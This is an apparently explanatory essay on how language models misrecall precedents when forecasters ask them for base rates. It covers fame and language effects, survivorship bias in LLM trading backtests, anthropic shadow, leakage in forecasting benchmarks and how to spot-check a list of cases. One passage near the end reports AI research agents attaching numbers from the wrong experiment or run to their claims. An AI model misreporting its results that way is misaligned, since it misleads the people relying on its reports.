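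Guey and colleagues included magnetic resonance imaging as a control because its main claimants are all associated with English. These claimants still gained 2 to 4 points when the question was in English, so gains that small may not mean much.

About 82% of the questions already named two claimants, so a forecaster who makes an open request for precedents, such as a list of coups, should expect lower naming rates. When the question was open, 11% of answers presented one claimant as the undisputed inventor, compared with 3% when it named two. Asking in a claimant's own language tripled the odds that the answer would mention that claimant when the question was open, compared with an 80% increase across all questions.

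It is unclear why language matters. Answers in a claimant's own language were slightly shorter than the others, so longer answers don't explain the effect. The size of the claimant's Wikipedia article in that language explained little of it.

### Famous wrong answers

Fame might also lead a model to include cases that don't belong in the reference class. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on multiple-choice questions while varying how famous the wrong options were. They scored each option's popularity from 0 to 1, based on Wikipedia page views. In one example, the right answer was Marie de' Medici (0.36), but a model chose Marguerite of Valois (1.00).

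In the "popular trap" version of the test, all three wrong options were more popular than the right one. On one set of 874 questions, DeepSeek-V2-Lite's rank correlation between answering correctly and the popularity of the chosen option was −0.89. The average over the 22 models was −0.86. DeepSeek-V2-Lite's correlation was only −0.23 when the wrong options were random, and +0.19 when the right answer was the most popular option.

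Most of the −0.89 correlation comes from the design of the questions. If every wrong option is more famous than the right one, every mistake is a choice of something more famous, so a model that guessed at random would also show a strongly negative correlation. DeepSeek-V2-Lite answered 31.2% of the questions correctly with random wrong options and 31.1% with famous ones, so the famous options didn't cause more mistakes overall.

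The larger models provide better evidence, even though their correlations were weaker. Famous wrong options reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from 65.1% to 58.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 62.8% to 55.4%, a real but moderate effect. The same effect could lead a model to include a famous coup from the wrong decade in a list, but Abdallah and colleagues tested only multiple-choice questions.

### Regions, wars and disasters

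The ListQA test of lists from memory provides more direct evidence. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran grouped its questions by continent and found that models of every family and size did worst on African and Asian subjects. The researchers suggest that training text covers these continents less well. The models did best on South America, followed by North America and Europe, but there were few South American questions, so the high scores there may partly reflect which subjects the annotators happened to pick. Most of the questions concern the United States, so a model's overall score is a poor measure of how it does on its weakest regions.

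The most useful test for forecasters would compare a model's list of wars, coups, disasters or technologies with a list compiled by experts, then check whether the cases the model missed were the obscure ones. No such test appears to have been published. *Using LLMs to create analytical datasets* (2025) comes closest. It compares a model-assisted dataset of events in Colombia with one from the country's Center for Historical Memory, and gives examples of events in each dataset that are missing from the other. The expert list was therefore incomplete too, and the examples don't show whether better-known events were more likely to be included.

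Some researchers deliberately ask models for important events. *Measuring Geopolitical Alignment and Economic Growth* (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to search the web for "consequential" events between pairs of countries from 1960 to 2024. The model recorded six between the United States and Russia in 2022, the year of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Such a selection may work well for measuring how friendly two governments are, but it would be a poor reference class for how often diplomatic disputes lead to sanctions, because disputes that led to nothing are the least likely to be included.

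### When fame distorts a base rate

Suppose there were 300 dam failures in 50 years and 30 of them, or 10%, killed more than ten people. Deadly failures get far more coverage, so a model finds 80% of them but only 20% of the rest. Its list has 24 deadly failures and 54 others, so the deadly share is 31%. The uneven omission described at the start has multiplied the odds that a listed failure is deadly by four.

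If the deadly failures killed 40 people each on average and the others killed one, the true average is 4.9 deaths per failure, but the average on the list is 13. The list also understates how often failures happen, at 1.6 a year instead of 6. These two errors partly cancel in an estimate of deaths per year, because the list includes most of the failures that killed many people. The estimate from the list is about 20 deaths a year, and the true figure is 29. The same list can therefore be tolerable for estimating total harm but very misleading about how bad a typical failure is.

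Over-representing well-known cases does not bias an estimated share if a case's fame is unrelated to the outcome. Suppose a forecaster wants to know what share of dam failures were caused by water flowing over the top of the dam. The model retrieves 80% of the 100 failures in English-speaking countries and 20% of the 200 elsewhere. If the true share is 30% in both groups, the model's list has 36 such failures out of 120, which is also 30%. The list gives the right share even though it includes only 120 of the 300 failures.

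If the share is 20% in English-speaking countries and 35% elsewhere, the overall share is still 30%, but the list gives 25%. The error is modest because the two groups don't differ much. Fame biases the estimate most when it depends directly on the outcome, as it often does when the outcome is deaths, money lost or governments overthrown.

### Searching by language, period and region

An obvious remedy is to ask the same question in several languages. The study of inventors suggests that this helps a little on average and a lot in a few cases, but Li and Shi's results seem to contradict it. Their questions covered 240 people and products in both English and Chinese, and recognition differed by no more than 4 percentage points between the two languages for any group.

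The two tests differ, however, because Li and Shi's questions supplied the name, whereas an open question about an invention requires the model to produce it. The language of a question may therefore have more effect on which cases the model names than on the information it gives about each one. If so, a forecaster should use the local languages to ask for the names of cases, but can then use English to ask for dates and outcomes.

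Combining lists from several languages can add false entries as well as real cases. Keeping only the cases that appear on several lists would bring the bias back, because those will mostly be the famous ones. The forecaster has to check a case that appears only on the Portuguese list, because it may be an invention or the kind of obscure precedent she was looking for.

No published test appears to measure how much a forecaster gains by asking a model about each period and region separately. The method should keep famous cases from crowding out the rest, since a request for dam failures in West Africa in the 1970s excludes well-known American ones. But it can't supply cases the model never learned, so without a search tool, the model may return a short or partly invented list for the regions where its recall is weakest.

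Separate lists are also useful when they turn up no additional cases. In the last dam example, the share is 20% for English-speaking countries (16 of 80) and 35% for the others (14 of 40), and both are correct. If the forecaster knows from another source that two thirds of all failures happened outside English-speaking countries, she can weight the two shares accordingly and get the true 30%. This works because the model finds cases evenly within each group. It wouldn't fix the first example, where coverage depended on the number of deaths, unless she already knew how many failures were deadly.

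## Missing failures and survivorship bias

A dam failure that got little coverage is still on record somewhere, so a better search can find it. Other cases leave no record, often because of how they turned out. A company that abandons a project may never announce it. A laboratory accident that infects nobody may go unreported, and perhaps only the people who were there know about a near miss. Statisticians call the resulting distortion survivorship bias.

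Suppose 200 companies tried to build a new kind of power plant, and 40 succeeded. The true success rate is 20%. All 40 successes left a public record, but only 40 of the 160 failures did. A search that finds every record returns 80 companies and gives a success rate of 50%. A search that finds half of each group's records returns 20 successes and 20 failures, which also gives 50%. Searching the same sources more thoroughly makes the list longer without making the base rate more accurate.

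Missing cases can also make the world look more dangerous than it is. If laboratories are more likely to report an accident when it infects someone, the share of reported accidents that caused an infection will be too high, just as the death rate among recorded cases in an epidemic is too high when mild cases go unrecorded.

### Trading strategies tested on past markets

Investors often backtest a trading strategy, which means simulating it on past prices. If they take the stocks from a current list of large companies, they leave out companies that went bankrupt or shrank, and almost any strategy looks better than it would have performed.

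*Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces FINSABER, a framework for testing claims that language models trade profitably. Most published tests had covered only a few months or about a year, often with fewer than ten stocks. The paper examines two strategies, FinMem and FinAgent, in which a model decides each day whether to buy, hold or sell.

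They first repeated a six-month test from 2022–23 on Tesla, Netflix, Amazon and Microsoft. FinMem's published gain on Tesla was 62%, but in the rerun it was 20% with GPT-4o-mini and 5% with GPT-4o, though Tesla's stock fell 20%. Results also varied widely between papers. FinMem's published gain on Microsoft was 23%, but it lost 22% in another paper's test, which ran two months longer.

Next they tested the same four stocks over 2004–2024, or as much of that period as each stock's data covered. Finally, they replaced the four with stocks chosen each year from the companies in the S&P 500 at the time, including some that later left the stock exchange. The table gives average annual returns in percent for some of these tests.

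| Stocks | Buy and hold | FinMem | FinAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 37.8 | 42.2 | 59.8 |
| Netflix | 23.9 | 12.6 | 16.8 |
| Five random index members | 6.7 | −0.1 | 4.5 |
| Five members with strong recent gains | 9.9 | 3.6 | 14.0 |

Over the long period, the models kept a clear lead on only one of the original four stocks, Tesla. On randomly chosen index members, both strategies did worse than buy and hold. FinAgent earned more than buy and hold on stocks with strong recent gains, but it took much more risk for its return. Its Sharpe ratio, the return above a risk-free rate divided by volatility, was 0.10, compared with 0.38 for buy and hold.

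Much of the reported advantage had therefore disappeared before any failed company entered the test. The last step then added companies that later dropped out, replaced four famous winners with more ordinary companies and shortened the test windows from two years to one. FINSABER shows that the published gains depended heavily on the choice of stocks and dates, but because this step made all three changes at once, it doesn't show how much survivorship alone contributed.

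Buy-and-hold returns averaged 22% a year for the original four stocks and 7% for random index members, which suggests that hindsight in picking winners mattered a lot. Li and colleagues cite studies of mutual funds that put the effect of survivorship at only 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points a year.

The effect can be much larger where companies enter and leave an index quickly. *Survivorship Bias in Emerging Market Small-Cap Indices* (2026) tests one strategy, without a language model, on two lists of small Indian companies. The strategy returned 26.2% a year on the 252 companies in the index today and 21.2% on all 1,437 that had belonged to it over nine years. The first list also leaves out companies that grew too large for the index, which probably lowered its return. Leaving out only the failures might therefore have raised the return by more than five points.

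Researchers can separate the biases more cleanly by changing one feature of a backtest at a time and measuring how much each bias inflates the result. *FINCosmos* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that does this.

Models may also remember how well-known stocks performed. FINSABER didn't remove this advantage, yet the models still lost. A follow-up, *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (Li, Wang and Ma, 2026), tried to subtract such memories from a model's decisions. For Qwen2.5-14B, this reduced the final value of simulated 2010–2020 portfolios by an average of 45% for five giant companies, by 27% for a medium-sized company and by about 1% for a small one. The method can't measure exactly how much of a result comes from memory, but the findings suggest that famous survivors inflate a backtest's returns both because they did well and because the model remembers that they did.

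Sometimes a forecaster can't remove survivorship bias but knows which way it skews the results. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) tests trading strategies devised by models on a current stock list with almost no delisted companies. A complete list would probably have made the strategies look worse, so the bias doesn't undermine the paper's finding that they had no advantage. A positive result from the same list would have been much harder to interpret.

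Researchers seldom deal with the problem. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (Kong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 164 papers on language models in finance and found that two (1.2%) mentioned survivorship bias. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 18 trading studies. Of the 14 for which the choice of assets was relevant, none reconstructed which assets had been available at the time or described how it handled those that dropped out. The 18 studies were hand-picked, so this doesn't give a rate for the whole field.

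A seemingly harmless selection rule can let later information into a list of cases. Xu and colleagues point out that the FinCon study included only stocks with more than 800 news articles, counting articles from the test period. CryptoTrade justified its choice of currencies with market values from June 2024, although some of its tests covered 2023. A forecaster makes the same mistake if she studies how new technologies fared by looking only at those with an encyclopedia article today.

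### Evidence about the models themselves

Kong and colleagues argue that survivorship bias also affects what models learn. Companies that fail or quietly leave the market get less news coverage, so they appear less often in training text and in test questions written from the news. Kong and colleagues cite a finding that models favor large companies when the evidence conflicts, but this could equally reflect a preference for famous names.

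The claim that a model asked for precedents will leave out failures and non-events is inferred from the sources it learns from and searches. None of these studies measures it in the models' answers, and the backtests don't settle it because the researchers supplied the stocks. Researchers could test it directly by asking a model to list every drug that entered clinical trials in a given year, then comparing its recall of drugs that won approval with its recall of those that didn't. They would have to compare drugs with similar press coverage, because otherwise fame could explain the difference.

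### Catastrophes that leave no observers

The most extreme gap in the historical record is events that would have left nobody to record them. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) call these unobservable histories the anthropic shadow. They argue that people who rely on the record will underestimate the chance of events that could wipe them out.

*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) quotes an example in which a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in each period and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. Out of 200 such planets, on average 100 would have an eruption in the first period, and people would survive on 10 of those. People would also still live on the 100 planets that had no eruption, so only 10 of the 110 inhabited planets, or 9%, would have an eruption on record. The true chance of 50% is 5.5 times as high. If every eruption killed everyone, no inhabited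 planet would have one on record, however common eruptions were.

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, had made a similar point about cosmic disasters that would destroy the Earth. They estimated how often such disasters happen from how late the Earth formed. If the disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster struck.

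Thomas accepts the factor of 5.5 but thinks people draw the wrong conclusion from it. The factor describes the record that survivors should expect if they already know the true rate. Forecasters have to infer the rate from the record, and long survival is itself evidence that the rate is low.

An example with two groups of 100,000 planets quantifies the two effects. The chance of an eruption in each period is 50% in the first group and one in 11, or about 9%, in the second. In both groups, people have a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. The table shows the expected results after 11 periods.

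| | 50% chance of eruption | 9% chance of eruption |
|---|---|---|
| Planets at the start | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Still inhabited after 11 periods | 139 | 39,104 |
| Inhabited, with exactly one past eruption | 54 | 3,855 |

A geologist on one of the inhabited planets finds one eruption in 11 periods, an observed rate of 9%. She should trust that rate, because among inhabited planets with the same record, safer planets outnumber dangerous ones 72 to 1. The record is found on 39% of the dangerous planets that are still inhabited and only 10% of the safer ones, but far more of the safer planets are still inhabited.

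The same holds for any number of periods. If $P$ is the chance of an eruption and $Q$ the chance of surviving one, the probability of a particular history with $k$ survived eruptions in $n$ periods is

$$P^k(1-P)^{n-k}Q^k$$

The last factor doesn't depend on $P$, so it doesn't affect which value of $P$ makes the history most likely. That value is $k/n$, the observed frequency, as it would be for a coin.

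The table treats the geologist as a random draw from all the inhabited planets. Philosophers disagree about that kind of reasoning, so Thomas offers another argument. Jill lives on Mars, where no volcanoes threaten her, and studies the Earth's history from there. She could have discovered that everyone on Earth had died, so the shadow doesn't affect her, and she can estimate the eruption rate from the observed frequency. Jack, on Earth, has the same geological evidence. The only relevant difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and neither fact is evidence about volcanoes.

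Other critics reach the same conclusion with different arguments. *Against Anthropic Shadow* uses the example of a planet where a catastrophe sometimes turns the sky green instead of killing everyone. *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* gives a Cold War example in which the chance of survival was 1% if the risk of nuclear extinction was high and 90% if it was low. Someone who first thought high and low risk equally likely should put the chance of high risk at 1.1% after surviving.

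The objection seems right to me as a matter of probability, but the original argument has something to it.

If catastrophes are frequent, the few survivors will find records that show misleadingly few of them. Thomas also acknowledges that his reply relies on contested views about how people should reason from their own existence. In some cases, the choice of method makes only a modest difference. Tegmark and Bostrom's method rules out, with 95% confidence, cosmic disasters more frequent than one every 2.5 billion years on average. Thomas calculates that reasoning directly from survival raises that minimum average interval to 4.5 billion years.

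Even if Thomas is right, a short period of survival is weak evidence. If the chance of a war that killed everyone were 1% a year, humanity would still have a 45% chance of surviving 80 years.

### Registers made before the outcomes

Thomas contrasts the volcano case with ordinary survivorship bias. David looks for ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet and finds that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. This tells him almost nothing about the diet, because he chose people who were still alive. If he had picked ten people at random when they were young and all of them had reached 100, he would have had good evidence.

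A forecaster can reduce survivorship bias by starting from a register compiled before the outcomes were known, such as patents, clinical trial registrations or building licences. She takes every entry from a given period and looks up what happened to each. FINSABER's yearly index lists work this way. The register has to be a dated copy, because a current list of licence holders may omit those whose licences have lapsed. It also can't include projects that people abandoned before registering them, so the base rate applies only to registered projects.

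A register also shows how many outcomes are missing, so the forecaster can report a range. Suppose it lists 200 projects, and a search agent finds that 30 were completed and 90 were abandoned but finds nothing on the other 80. Dropping those 80 gives a completion rate of 25%. The true rate could be anywhere from 15%, if all 80 failed, to 55%, if all 80 were completed. Completed projects usually leave more traces than abandoned ones, so the true rate is probably nearer to 15%.

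Where no register exists, a forecaster can ask for failures separately, with terms such as "cancelled", "withdrawn" or "suspended". This helps find failures that were described in different terms, but it can't recover those that left no record. If she searches harder for failures than for successes, the share of failures on her list will also partly reflect her effort. The extra search is still a useful check, because if it adds many failures, the list is probably still missing others.

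## From wrong recall to wrong forecasts

A faulty base rate does harm only if it affects the forecast, and a model may correct for it using current news. Researchers usually measure forecast accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), averaged over many questions. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

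If an event has a true probability $p$ and the forecaster states $q$, her expected score is

$$p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The first term comes from chance, which nobody can avoid, and the second is the amount her error adds to the score. In the merger example, the lopsided search raised the estimated base rate from 10% to 18%. A forecaster who relied on that rate alone would have an expected score of 0.096 instead of 0.090. Her score hardly changes, even though her probability is nearly twice the true one. A model can therefore have a good Brier score and still be badly wrong, in relative terms, about unlikely events.

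### Misremembered markets

Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, examined whether models forecast worse where their memory is worse. They took yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events and the price of a "yes" contract serves as a rough probability. Of these questions, 1,300 came from markets that had closed in 2023 or 2024, and 1,350 from markets still open and due to close between September 2026 and the end of 2029. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the questions without search.

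For each closed market, the model gave a probability and stated whether it remembered the event. If it did, it also gave the outcome and at least two supporting details. A wrong outcome scored 0, a right outcome with clear errors in the details scored 0.5, and a fully correct memory scored 1. A smaller model checked the details on the web, with lenient instructions to overlook dates that were off by only a few days, so the paper's opening example of faulty recall, an Emmy award dated a week late, might have passed as correct.

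The researchers then found the ten closed markets most similar to each question by comparing wording and category labels, giving rarer words more weight. They excluded markets about the same event, since the outcome of one question about an election would reveal the outcome of another.

Forecasts were clearly worse when the model misremembered more of those ten neighbors. Compared with a memory that had the right outcome but some wrong details, each wrong memory was associated with a Brier score about 0.02 higher (the coefficient on the share of wrong memories was 0.20). Each absent memory was associated with an increase of less than 0.01 (a coefficient of 0.07). Getting the details right as well as the outcome made no detectable difference.

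For comparison, the models' average Brier score on closed markets was 0.10, so two or three wrong neighbors would matter a good deal. But that many wrong neighbors were probably unusual. When a model recalled an outcome, its average memory score was about 0.91, so at most about one recalled outcome in ten was wrong. Models are wrong far more often when they write lists from memory, but then they have to produce the cases themselves.

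It makes sense that a wrong memory would do more harm than none, because it pushes the forecast toward the wrong outcome, while a model with no memory of the event can hedge. Bhaskara and colleagues call these memories "confident-wrong", though the models were less confident in them than in their correct memories.

However, the evidence for this explanation is weaker than it looks. The main text describes the central regression as a test on later markets, but the appendix shows that it used the closed ones. The probabilities came from the prompt that told the models to use any memory of the event, so many of these "forecasts" were memories. The breakdown into wrong and absent memories probably used the closed markets too, because it needs known outcomes. A model that misremembers ten similar markets may also misremember the eleventh without reasoning from the other ten.

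Nobody knows yet how the open markets will turn out, so "worse" there means further from the market price. A better memory of the neighbors went with a smaller squared distance from the price (a coefficient of −0.028, p = 0.008). This result calls for caution because the models had no search and their training data ended more than a year earlier, while traders had read the news. A model could also disagree with the price and be right. It is also unclear why the regression covers 1,897 markets and 5,724 forecasts when the paper reports only 1,350 markets and 5,038 forecasts for these four models.

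The relation appeared only when the researchers compared different models on the same question. When they compared questions within a subject area, a model's memory of similar events didn't predict how far its forecast was from the price (p = 0.64). If that holds up, testing this memory may help a forecaster choose between models, but it won't help her predict which of her questions a model will get wrong.

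The design is also observational, as Bhaskara and colleagues acknowledge. Thin coverage of a subject in the training text may cause both poor recall and poor forecasts. Replacing the neighbors with random or dissimilar markets made the relation disappear, so general differences in quality between models can't explain it, but thin coverage of a narrow subject still could.

### Prompts that ask for a base rate

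If models tend to neglect base rates, telling them to start from one might help. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 prompts with a plain request for a probability. Without using search, four models from 2024 answered 100 questions that resolved in December 2024. One prompt asked "what is the historical frequency of similar events?" and told the model to adjust from there. The table gives the estimated change in Brier score for four of the prompts, where a negative number is an improvement.

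| Instruction | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Estimate how many of 100 similar cases would have the outcome | −0.014 |
| Start from the base rate, then adjust | −0.011 |
| Use several reference classes | −0.004 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |

With 37 prompts, a few would look helpful by chance, so the researchers corrected for the number of tests. After that correction, no prompt improved accuracy in the main analysis, and the Bayesian prompt made it significantly worse and pushed forecasts further from 50%. A simpler analysis found small, significant gains for the first two prompts, but it treated all answers as independent even though every model and prompt was tested on the same 100 questions. In a second experiment with six models, combining the base-rate prompt with step-by-step reasoning had no effect.

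Base rates may still be useful despite these results. Schoenegger and colleagues scored only the final probabilities, so the models may have followed the instruction but started from a wrong base rate. Base rates were also of little use for some of the questions, such as whether a French weather station would record a higher temperature a week later. All six models are now old, and a newer one might gain more from the instruction or already start from a base rate without it.

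### Search that corrects and search that misleads

Search can help a model correct a faulty memory. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) asked eight recent models 287 questions as if the date were 1 July 2026. Each model answered once without tools and again with access to saved news, web pages from before that date, or both. Search improved the average accuracy of all eight. GPT-6 Astra's Brier score improved from about 0.21 without tools to 0.17 with both sources, and models that read more pages generally gained more.

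The researchers also counted the questions on which the models did worse, on average, than a constant forecast of 50%. Search fixed this problem on 41 questions but caused it on 11 others. On another 76, the models did worse than the constant forecast with or without search.

One forecast that search corrected was whether the Bank of Korea would leave its interest rate at 2.5% in July. Without search, the models extrapolated from a long run of meetings with no change and gave that outcome a probability of 60 to 83%. Search turned up a split vote at the previous meeting, hints from the governor and rising inflation. Every model then lowered its probability to 30% or less, and the bank raised the rate. The models' original base rate may have been historically accurate, but it wasn't a good guide to that meeting.

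Search misled some models about whether India would launch an uncrewed test of its Gaganyaan spacecraft by mid-September. With only the saved news, no model put the chance of a launch above 40%. With web search instead, four models' forecasts rose to between 50 and 75%. Two cited a launch window relayed on social media and gave it more weight than newer guidance from the head of the program, who expected the launch at the end of the year or later. The launch didn't happen. When the models had both sources, only two of the eight forecasts stayed above 30%.

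A third example is a reference-class error. The question was whether the US Mint would release a coin bearing Donald Trump's likeness by September, and search lowered every model's probability. In the runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the models found and correctly reported the months-long production schedule of a gold coin, but applied it to any Trump coin. The Mint released a $1 coin on a faster schedule.

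### Forecasting accuracy in 2026

Despite these faults, models with search now forecast about as well as very good human forecasters on the usual kinds of questions. FutureSearch tested agents on 2,386 past questions between June and August 2026. Its own system, which combines several runs, came first with a score of 0.116, and Claude Opus 5 came second with 0.120 (both figures include some numerical questions on a comparable scale). Claude Opus 4.8 came third with 0.132, despite its modest score on Deep Research Bench.

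Live tournaments point the same way. Metaculus regularly compares the ten best bots from its tournament with ten professional forecasters, whose answers the bots can't see. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed by 20 points per question. In Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December, the gap was 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.94). People still held the top four individual places. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in August in the Metaculus Cup, where bots and people compete directly. A year earlier, he had written that models couldn't compete with the best people.

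ForecastBench continually tests forecasts on unresolved questions and compares models with superforecasters, who are people with exceptional forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced in July that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the benchmark compares improving models with a human score that hasn't been updated since. The institute acknowledges that its statistical adjustment for this gap becomes less reliable over time, and it planned to collect new human forecasts in the fall.

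About half of the benchmark consists of "dataset" questions, which come from published series such as interest rates and conflict counts. The institute notes that models may have an advantage on these questions because they can look up a lot of data and work out base rates. Since the record already exists in a table, doing well on them is little evidence that a model can assemble a reference class from scattered pages.

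The other questions come from prediction platforms, and entrants receive the current market price. Dominus (2026) calculated that by 11 August none of the 527 forecasters tested had demonstrably beaten that price, after correcting for the number of tests. A system could therefore get close to the top by copying the price, without any base rate of its own. When Wang and colleagues blocked prediction-market sites, the best models still matched the market across 54 questions. This is better evidence of independent skill, though the sample is small.

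### What news and averaging can repair

Decisive news can make up for a poor base rate. Suppose a regulator takes a step that is 200 times as likely before a blocked merger as before one that goes through. The probability that the merger will be blocked then rises to 96% from the true base rate of 10%, or to 98% from a faulty base rate of 18%. The faulty base rate still doubles the odds, but the two forecasts are now only 2 percentage points apart, compared with 8 without the news.

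Averaging several forecasts also helps if their errors differ. If ten forecasts each have a typical error of 10 percentage points and the errors are independent, their average has a typical error of about 3 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average still has a typical error of more than 7 points. Models that learned from similar text and found the same web pages will share many errors. For example, Disney's live-action *Moana* took $43.1 million in its first weekend, but every model in the study by Wang and colleagues had given it at least a 72% chance of taking more than $56.6 million, because every published forecast was too high.

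Adding weak forecasters can also make an average worse. In Wilson's summer results, a team of the ten best bots roughly tied with the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots was 12 points behind.

Neither remedy helps much with rare or distant events. Nobody has yet reported anything specific about a dam that will fail in 2036, so the forecast consists almost entirely of the base rate. If the models' base rates all come from the same well-known failures, averaging their forecasts will preserve the error.

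Such errors are also hard to detect from results. A forecaster who says 2% when the true probability is 1% worsens her expected Brier score by only 0.0001. It would take about 1,600 independent questions of this kind for the average difference to reach two standard errors. With the merger figures of 18% and 10%, it would take 225.

Current tests contain few long-horizon questions. Wang and colleagues' questions had a median horizon of 62 days and a maximum of 184. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls it an open question whether good calibration would carry over to vaguer questions with long horizons, such as when AI will match human abilities. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, also discusses conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a market crash. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research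 Institute had found models significantly worse at these. Experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought models were still behind the best humans.

### Later information in tests on past questions

Most tests with large samples use questions that have already resolved, because waiting for new ones takes months. Information from after the forecast date may leak into these tests. That would hide the effect of wrongly recalled base rates, since a model with a hint of the outcome can forecast well without a sound base rate.

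*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways a test can give away its answers, including through the choice of questions. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, and a researcher uses the question in a test in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so only a "no" could have been settled by then, and a model can deduce the answer from the test's date. In one published dataset, at least 3.8% of the questions had resolved early in this way, and in another at least 10% were trivial for a similar reason.

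Search can also leak later information into a forecast. Web pages can be edited without their listed date changing, and search engines rank old pages using newer data. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and limited the results to before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became widely known only with Covid. A model looking for precedents for a pandemic "as of 2018" would get a strong hint about what happened later.

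The model may also have learned the outcome in training. A developer's stated cutoff date doesn't guarantee that the training data contains nothing later. Telling the model to forget what it learned isn't a reliable fix, according to work cited in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), and the Federal Reserve study of recalled economic data found signs of the same problem. If the questions come from a prediction site, the training data may also include the human forecasts that the model's are compared with.

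The recent tests take precautions against leaked outcomes. FutureSearch checked Claude Opus 5, whose training data ran to May 2026, by asking about five events from that month, including the Eurovision winner. It got none right, and its lead over other models was no larger on the questions closest to its cutoff. Wang and colleagues used an archive of news pages that a public web crawler had captured before the forecast date and Wikipedia articles as they stood then. This archive can't contain later information, and it alone produced about four fifths of the gain from search, so leakage through web search can't account for most of that gain. The Metaculus tournaments avoid leaked outcomes altogether because they ask about events that haven't happened yet.

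Even without a leak, the way people choose questions can make a model look more accurate than it is. Wang and colleagues built two earlier sets around March 2026. In the set from Polymarket, 22% of the questions resolved "yes", compared with 63% in the set that AI agents wrote. Anyone who answered 22% to every Polymarket question would have had a Brier score of about 0.17, the same as GPT-6 Astra's on the July questions, without knowing anything about individual events.

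## How to spot-check a list of precedents

Forecasting scores reveal little about errors in the base rates of rare or distant events, so a forecaster has to check the list of precedents to catch them. Suppose a union has just called a national rail strike, and she wants to know how likely it is to last more than two weeks. A search agent returns 400 national rail strikes since 1970 and records 56, or 14%, as lasting that long. She doesn't have time to research all 400, but she can check some and test whether the agent missed any strikes.

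### Writing down the inclusion rule

Before she opens any source, she should write down what counts as a precedent. For example, she should decide whether to include a strike that affects only one of several national operators, and whether walkouts every Friday for two months are one strike or eight. If she settles such questions as they come up, she may lean toward the answer she already expects.

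A written rule also helps when several people or models check the list, because reviewers can disagree widely about what is relevant, as Cormack and Grossman found in the opioid document reviews.

The rule also needs dates. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran had their annotators ask which branches of a café chain opened from 2000 to 2024, instead of which branches it has, so that the right answer wouldn't change. The forecaster decides to count strikes that began between 1970 and 2025 and stopped most trains across a country. A strike ends when staff return to work, so eight Friday walkouts count as eight one-day strikes.

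### Checking the entries

She picks 60 of the 400 entries at random, since the first 60 might be the most famous. For each one, she opens the source and separately checks whether the strike meets the rule and how long it lasted. She can't find any source for two of the strikes, and four others affected only one region. So 10% of the sample is wrong, and the 95% confidence interval for the whole list's error rate is about 5% to 20%.

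A spot-check needs to confirm that the number in the source describes the listed precedent, because the same number may appear there for something else. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) traced 256 numerical claims in papers by AI research agents back to the agents' own files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the files but came from the wrong experiment, metric or run. A check that only looked for the number would have accepted 87 to 95% of these misattributed claims. Similarly, a model might list a one-day rail strike as lasting 17 days because the article about it mentions an earlier strike that did.

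People misreport their sources too. *sciwrite-lint* (2026), which describes software for checking scientific papers, cites a 2017 review that found quotation errors in 14.5% of cases. Most of these errors were claims that the cited work did not support. If a web page cites a newspaper for the length of a strike, the forecaster should therefore check the length in the newspaper itself.

### How many entries to check

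Suppose she had checked only 30 entries and found no errors. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of that result is $(1-p)^{30}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is 9.5%. A clean sample of 30 is therefore compatible with an error rate of nearly 10%. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit after $n$ checks without an error is about $3/n$, so 100 clean checks lower the limit to about 3%, and 300 lower it to about 1%.

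For ListQA, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran checked 481 of their reference answers against the Wikipedia tables behind them. Eight (1.7%) had errors, with a 95% interval of 0.8 to 3.2%, so even 481 checks left a fourfold range for the error rate. At least three people had already reviewed every question, and most of the remaining errors came from ambiguous wording rather than wrong facts. The audit could not detect mistakes in the Wikipedia tables because it treated them as correct.

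A random sample is an inefficient way to check a rare outcome. Only eight of the 60 entries the forecaster sampled were recorded as long strikes, and the base rate depends heavily on such entries, so she checks all 56 of them in the full list. Only 16 lasted more than two weeks. Another six don't belong on the list, and the other 34 were shorter than recorded. In most of these 34, the agent had recorded the length of a whole dispute that included several brief walkouts.

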